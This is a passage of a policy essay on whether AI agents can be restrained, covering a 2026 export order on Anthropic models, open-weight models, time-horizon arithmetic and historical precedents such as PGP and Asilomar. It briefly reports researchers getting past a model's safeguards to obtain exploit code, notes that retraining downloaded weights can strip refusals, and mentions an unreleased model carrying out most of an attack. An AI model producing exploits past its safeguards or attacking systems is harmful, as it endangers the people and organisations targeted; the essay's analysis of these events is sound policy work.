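Commerce used an export law, claiming that it covers an AI model and that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown describes both claims as novel. Anthropic complied but objected to how the government had used its power. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute.

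The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

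If that is right, an attacker who wanted these particular results lost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the comparison covered only what was in Amazon's report. A better technique might have got more out of Fable 5 than any weaker model could provide.

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, letting what its letter called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a provider can weaken a hosted agent for some tasks without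 shutting it off.

The 19 days were a small setback for most agents, since people using Claude Code could go back to Opus 4.8. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 13 per cent in 19 days, so even a worldwide freeze of that length would have made little difference to users.

The order had a more lasting effect on how companies release models. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a general release in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In August the administration completed a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it remains unclear which models the framework covers.

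Foreign developers used the episode to promote their models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business could download and run on its own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls. The order can have affected only the timing and marketing of these releases, because a competitive model can't be trained overnight, though Graylin and Rosenwasser present them as a market response to the order.

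They also report that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. In late 2024, their share of its traffic was under 2 per cent. The article appeared less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of that growth must have come before it. OpenRouter's customers also like to compare models, and other businesses may be slower to switch. Still, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites a technology industry source who said that foreign customers would now hesitate to commit to American AI. Such hesitation is reasonable for a business whose agents could suddenly stop working.

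### Anthropic's limits on OpenClaw

Anthropic had already restricted some agents in April, for commercial reasons. Until then, people could run OpenClaw on a Claude subscription for a flat fee of $20 to $200 a month. On 3 April Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover this. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," he said, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). OpenClaw users could still use the same models, but had to pay according to how much they used.

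The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimated that an OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude, and that people were running more than 135,000 copies. That cost can apply only to very heavy use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens, so $1,000 would buy 333 million. If each step sent 100,000 tokens, the agent would have to take a step every 26 seconds for 24 hours to spend that much. But some ordinary users reported that their costs had risen by a factor of 10 to 50.

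Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own scaffold and then locking out open source. He and an investor, Dave Morin, had asked Anthropic to reconsider, but they said they got only a week's delay.

In May Anthropic partly relented and gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside scaffolds. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that many users were still angry and some said they were switching to Codex. OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex.

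Anthropic was still willing to sell access, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a provider refused access on safety grounds. Customers could not get around that kind of refusal by paying more. The episode suggests that price restrains hobbyists, and that when one provider turns users away, a competitor will try to win them. A rule that bound every provider would stop competitors from taking those users, at least among hosted models.

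### Changing the model and keeping the agent

OpenClaw users can switch away from a model provider by changing a setting. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that this works because the program handles its connection to the model separately from everything else.

Travis Media's *How to Switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT (And Why Everyone Is)*, written while users were waiting for Anthropic to clarify its rules, says the switch takes about five minutes and preserves the agent's memory, scheduled jobs and messaging channels. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst describes switching an OpenClaw assistant from Anthropic's models to Kimi 2.5, which made it about 20 times cheaper to run. The analyst kept a Claude subscription for serious programming, so the cheaper model was an adequate substitute for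 only some work.

The effect of a withdrawal therefore depends on the next best model. If the best model a user can get has a time horizon of h₁ and the second best has h₂, withdrawing the first shortens the agent's horizon by a fraction

1 − h₂/h₁

Suppose three companies sell models with horizons of 27, 24 and 20 hours, and the best open-weight model has a horizon of 8.5 hours. Withdrawing the first model would shorten the longest horizon available to users by 11 per cent, and withdrawing all three would shorten it by 69 per cent. The government would then have no provider left to give orders to, and people could still run agents with a horizon of 8.5 hours.

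### Models that run without a provider

An open-weight model is a set of files that people can copy like any others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

A program called Ollama can run the model on a home computer, in place of a provider. In *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI*, Roumeliotis and Sapkota (2026) built a prototype that combined Ollama with OpenClaw, and found that performance improved steadily as they added components such as tools and memory. An agent built this way depends much less on outside companies and can do some of its work offline. The experiment does not show that such an agent would perform as well as one using a frontier model.

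Memory limits what people can run at home. A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, needs N × b / 8 bytes. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.5 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Willison (2026) wrote in November about running a Qwen 3.8 model of that size on his laptop. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

People who want a very large open-weight model therefore usually rent computers or pay a company to run it for them. Governments can regulate those companies, and Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models among the ideas in the American debate. That would affect many businesses, but not someone running a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop or a company with its own servers in another country.

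Safeguards are also weaker in a downloaded model. Classifiers like the one Anthropic added in June run on the provider's servers, so someone using a downloaded model can leave them out. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can train it further, and researchers have generally found that this can weaken or remove the refusals. Some newer safeguards make this retraining slower and more expensive, but none has made it impossible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that better safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could reduce the risks. These measures would be worth having, but they would not let anyone withdraw a model after a mistake.

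American policy treats open-weight models more leniently than hosted ones. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the White House, in its August framework, asks companies to submit only their most capable closed models for testing before release and exempts American open-weight models. A writer for Tech Policy Press thinks a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse their developers from reducing the risks.

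There is a good case for reviewing open-weight models more carefully than hosted ones. When Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic could repair it for every user within weeks. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one, so a review before release is the last chance to stop a mistake. However, a compulsory review might face a legal challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

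### What a lag of six months means

The effect of restricting hosted models depends on how far open-weight models trail them. Özcan and colleagues put the performance gap at about 15 per cent and think it may keep shrinking. Graylin and Rosenwasser place the leading Chinese models at or near the frontier, which suits their argument that restrictions fail.

Neither description can be converted directly into months, because models that score almost the same on one test can score far apart on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, but that test has become too easy to distinguish the best models. The two could still differ a great deal on tasks that take days.

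If the lag is known, or assumed, the formula for the agent overhang also gives its effect on agents. When the frontier models' time horizon h doubles every d months, open-weight models that follow the same path m months later have a horizon of

h / 2^(m/d)

In November 2026 METR put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag shortens the horizon by a factor of about 3.2, to 8.5 hours. The table shows the result for other lags and for METR's older doubling time of seven months.

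| Assumed lag | Horizon if the frontier doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 months | 2.7 hours | 8.2 hours |
| 24 months | 16 minutes | 2.5 hours |

Which models people can run depends on their hardware. A model that fits on a laptop will usually be weaker than the best open-weight model, so a hobbyist might be a year or more behind the frontier while a company with its own servers is only a few months behind.

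The calculation assumes that the lag stays constant and that everyone uses equally good scaffolds. It also relies on METR's well-defined tasks, so the hours are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an agent could do in an office or in an attack. An error in the 27-hour figure would change every number in the table, but not the ratios between them.

Faster progress makes a six-month lag more valuable but doesn't lengthen it. If agents became dangerous at a horizon of 270 hours, ten times the present figure, frontier models would reach that point in about 12 months at the faster rate, and open-weight models in about 18. Completely blocking public access to the frontier models would therefore give everybody else six more months to prepare.

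As prices fall, more people can afford to use a model of any given ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

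At the average rate, an agent that costs $1,000 a day to run would cost about $77 a day after one year and $6 after two. Users whose costs rose 10 to 50 times in April would be back at their old price in 11 to 18 months if they accepted the same level of ability. Prices for the newest models fall much more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. Price can therefore keep many hobbyists from using the newest models, but they will be able to afford today's abilities fairly soon.

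### Who is delayed

Restricting hosted models delays some people more than others. Businesses and ordinary users lose the most because they rely on hosted models and don't want to hide. An attacker who already uses an open-weight model loses nothing at first but has to wait longer for a better one.

Organisations selected for access may lose nothing from a restriction. According to Fortune (2026), about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos in June through Anthropic's cyber defence programme. If such firms use their head start to repair software that everybody depends on, the delay also protects people who never get the model. But if they mostly use it to get ahead of their competitors, the public goes without the model and gains little safety in return.

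Restricting the public release of models would not stop the companies that train them from using them. Such a rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack.

Companies could make a large difference by keeping their strongest models to themselves, and so could developers by no longer publishing open weights. The next table shows where time horizons would be a year later. It assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and a six-month lag, and starts everyone from the November 2026 figures, although the companies' internal models are probably ahead of those.

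| Policy for one year | Best hosted model open to the public | Best open-weight model | Best model inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 270 hours | 86 hours | 270 hours |
| No stronger hosted models released | 27 hours | 86 hours | 270 hours |
| No new open-weight models | 270 hours | 8.5 hours | 270 hours |
| Both | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 270 hours |

The second row shows the danger of restricting only hosted models. Open-weight models would catch up with the hosted ones after six months. From then on, anyone who wanted the best available agent would have to use a model that nobody can withdraw, so the restriction would move people away from the providers who can monitor them. Catching up might take longer than six months if open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, because they would have no stronger hosted models to learn from.

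If open-weight releases stopped and hosted ones continued, providers would control access to almost all of the most capable agents. The gap between these agents and those outside providers' control would grow from about 3-fold to 32-fold within a year. People would still improve the old open-weight models with further training and better scaffolds, so the 8.5-hour figure would probably rise slowly.

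Restricting agents this way would require developers in several countries to stop releasing open models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Chinese developers might also choose to stop publishing their best models, for example if selling access became more profitable, but nobody else can count on that.

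Even with both restrictions, the companies' own models would reach 270 hours, because a company could still train a model and use it internally as an agent. Preventing that would require a halt to training, and companies and governments would have to maintain the halt while many of them still wanted the results.

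## Whether wanted technologies have been held back before

People who think agents are inevitable assume that societies never hold back a technology they want for long. Earlier attempts at restraint offer one test of that assumption.

### The case that restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators stopped researchers from testing strep A vaccines on people, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with quite different cultures ended up with similar restrictions on many of these technologies.

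Some technologies were slow to arrive even though nobody opposed them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. This is a good answer to Gwern's remark that the pressure to build agents will always be there, because that pressure could still be weak.

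Grace also doubts that countries developing AI are in an ordinary arms race. In her simplest game, building a weapon costs 1 unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes the other's 10 units. She then adds a chance, q, that building destroys everything both players own. Her numbers give one player these average results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
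| Build | 9 − 20q | −1 − 10q |

A player does better by building than by holding back if q is below 45 per cent when the rival holds back, or below 90 per cent when the rival builds. In Grace's example, q is 50 per cent, so each player does best by copying the other.

These numbers hold if extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, the first threshold falls to about 8 per cent, which is within the 5 to 10 per cent that Grace gives as the typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction. But the second threshold stays at 90 per cent, because a player who holds back while the rival builds faces the same risk of extinction. Two governments that took the danger seriously could therefore still race if neither expected the other to stop.

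The best reply to Grace is that restraint only delays a technology. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. Grace answers that even a one-year delay would give safety researchers more time and the public a chance to change its mind, as it did about Covid in February 2020. She adds that regulation and public distaste have often slowed technologies by much more than a year or two.

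Grace's list is less useful for judging agents because none of its entries is software. A vaccine trial needs patients and a reactor needs a site, so a regulator knows whom to refuse. Grace also says she is guessing at the economic value of the listed technologies.

### Encryption software and the First Amendment

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that scrambles email so that only the intended recipient can read it. He gave it away in June 1991, fearing that Congress would soon require a way for the government to read everyone's messages. Zimmermann wrote in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that PGP spread worldwide and became the standard way to encrypt email.

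The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann over PGP for three years. In *News Release*, his lawyer, Dubois (1996), published a federal prosecutor's letter saying there would be no charges. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) suggested that the case had made PGP more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour.

MIT Press printed the whole program as a book, *PGP Source Code and Internals*, in a typeface that a computer could scan. The government had already allowed another book containing encryption code to be exported, but it treated a floppy disk with essentially the same code as a munition. The Los Angeles Times article *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* reported that critics considered the law unenforceable because people could ship the code in print and the technology was already circulating worldwide.

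The controls had more effect on companies. For much of the decade, American firms could easily export only products with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French student used a network of computers to find one in eight days. The American versions used 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3 × 10^26 times as many. So people abroad could get strong encryption from a hobbyist's program, while the commercial software that most of them used was much weaker. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, less than nine years after PGP appeared.

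By then the controls were also being challenged in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he needed a licence even for his academic paper and a set of instructions in English. He sued, and in May 1999 two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favour.

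In the majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to export it was therefore a "prior restraint", a form of censorship before publication that American courts almost never accept. Such a scheme is lawful only if officials must decide by a short deadline, a court can quickly review the decision, and the government has to prove its case. Under the export rules, officials could avoid their 90-day deadline by referring an application to the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The government objected that code can also control a machine, but the majority held that it was still protected as speech.

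The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court's chief judge withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*), and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third, in a 2001 case about copying DVDs, allowed the government to regulate what code does.

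An American law that required a licence to publish an agent scaffold would therefore probably face a serious constitutional challenge. A law against running certain agents would be much easier to defend. Fletcher's reasoning applies poorly to model weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of an idea.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from viruses that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause, although no law required it.

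The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased, though they still ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies. In 1977 a team in San Francisco broke the guidelines by using a carrier for foreign genes that the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 as researchers became less worried, and by 1982 companies were selling insulin made by modified bacteria.

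Asilomar is good evidence that experts can stop when they see a danger. But only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on a few funders and journals that could punish anyone who ignored the rules. The laboratories also had no products to withdraw and expected to resume soon. Agent developers would have to pause when millions of customers were already using their products.

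### Human cloning

The restraint on cloning people has probably lasted the longest with the fewest known breaches. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and dozens of countries later made it a crime to create a cloned child. The United Nations declaration against human cloning, adopted in 2005, is not binding, and the US Congress has never passed a national ban.

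Nearly 30 years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The company Clonaid said in 2002 that it had produced one, but it never provided evidence. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and a court sent him to prison. Grace considers genetic manipulation of humans a striking case because countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to refrain.

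But human cloning was easy to give up. The Scottish team made 277 attempts to get one lamb, and most people who want children have better options. A doctor who tried it would need donated eggs and a woman willing to carry the child, and would risk losing their licence. The case shows that restraint can last for decades without a treaty, but it doesn't show that restraint would last if demand were strong.

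### Nuclear and biological weapons

Governments wanted nuclear weapons much more than anyone wanted human clones. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

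The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from making nuclear weapons but lets them use nuclear power. The ban is workable because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to make. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, and they check that none is missing from the plants they monitor. American protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan a reason not to build their own nuclear weapons.

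Grace describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany by limiting what was published. Some researchers sent their papers to journals to establish that they had made their discoveries first, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. AI companies could use a similar arrangement for training methods, but it would not help once somebody had published the method.

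The ban on biological weapons shows that a country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. The treaty took effect in 1975, but the Soviet Union expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

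Small groups have had less success than states. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but it failed to kill anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin and later attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. A lack of practical skill held the cult back, as it does many would-be weapon makers. It is a much smaller barrier to building an agent, because an existing model can write the scaffold.

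### Which precedent fits which agent

A hobbyist's agent and a frontier laboratory's agent are too different for one precedent to show whether both can be prevented. The table's entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Who could build it | Cost | Scarce materials | Visibility | Private profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's agent | Millions of people | A few dollars and up | None, if a good model is available | Very low | Usually small |
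| Frontier laboratory's agent | About ten companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Advanced chips and electricity | High for data centres, low for what runs inside | Very large |
| Encryption software in 1991 | Thousands of programmers | A programmer's time | None | Very low | Small for PGP, large for software firms |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A limited number of laboratories | A research grant | Some enzymes and bacterial strains | Fairly high, through grants and papers | Little at the time |
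| Human cloning | Specialised clinics and laboratories | High for each birth | Human eggs and willing mothers | High once a child is born | Small |
| Nuclear weapons | Industrialised states | Billions of dollars | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High for plants and tests | Very little |
| Biological weapons | States and a few skilled groups | Moderate | Dangerous strains | Low, because the work can resemble vaccine research | Very little |

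The hobbyist's agent closely resembles the encryption program PGP, since both are small programs that one person can write and give away but cannot take back. The US government could not contain PGP with export controls and a criminal investigation, and Anthropic could not contain Claude Code with copyright after it leaked. Like the encryption rules, a law against agent scaffolds would probably weaken commercial products without stopping hobbyists.

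The frontier laboratory's agent is closer to a nuclear weapon, because it is expensive, needs scarce materials and has few builders. Inspectors could count chips much as they count uranium. But a laboratory that gives up a dangerous model may lose its best product, while a reactor operator loses little by not making bombs. Chips also have many harmless uses, and an inspector who finds a data centre doesn't know what is running inside. In this respect the laboratory is more like a biological weapons programme, so an agreement would be easy to break in secret unless it gave inspectors access to the companies' records.

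None of the precedents involved both a small number of builders and a very large private profit, so none closely matches the laboratory's agent. The encryption case is the closest on profit. American software companies complained for years that export controls cost them foreign sales, and the government eventually relaxed them.

### Concern and restraint in 2026

The share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, according to surveys by the Pew Research Center. In a Gallup survey in 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety even if that meant slower development. Such answers make it easier for a politician to propose a law, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer, so the surveys don't show how many people would give up an agent they use at work.

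*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for the ability to slow down later and did not promise to stop working in the meantime.

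Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the models of the time. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

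Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. But Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. The company meant to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

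Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thought it would make much less difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though the group thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds up, whose assumptions nobody has been able to test. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, though the independent evaluators Anthropic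 has begun to admit might be able to.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay can exceed the wait because the rule applies again to each new model. It stays well short of a year because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick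 fog near the Grand Canyon.

The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years. Since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and relies more on domestic action.

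The White House has preferred voluntary promises. In late September President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, noted that the accord created no legally binding rules.

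Talks between the United States and China have produced little that binds either country. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They did agree to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

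After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. Even a strict version of the agreement would not affect the agents that companies sell.

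A communication channel between governments can still lead to stronger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and no AI incident so far has frightened governments that much.

A restraint is binding if the party it restrains cannot cancel it alone. Few of the steps taken in 2026 meet that standard.

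| Step | What it restrains | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| White House accord | Companies' internal safety practices | Mainly the companies themselves |
| Anthropic's training delay | One pretraining run | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Early use of a new model in capabilities research | Anthropic |
| US–China understanding | Military decisions made without people | Neither side has explained |
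| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | The Commerce Department |

Only the June order clearly passes the test, but it lasted just 19 days and left Anthropic free to train its next model.
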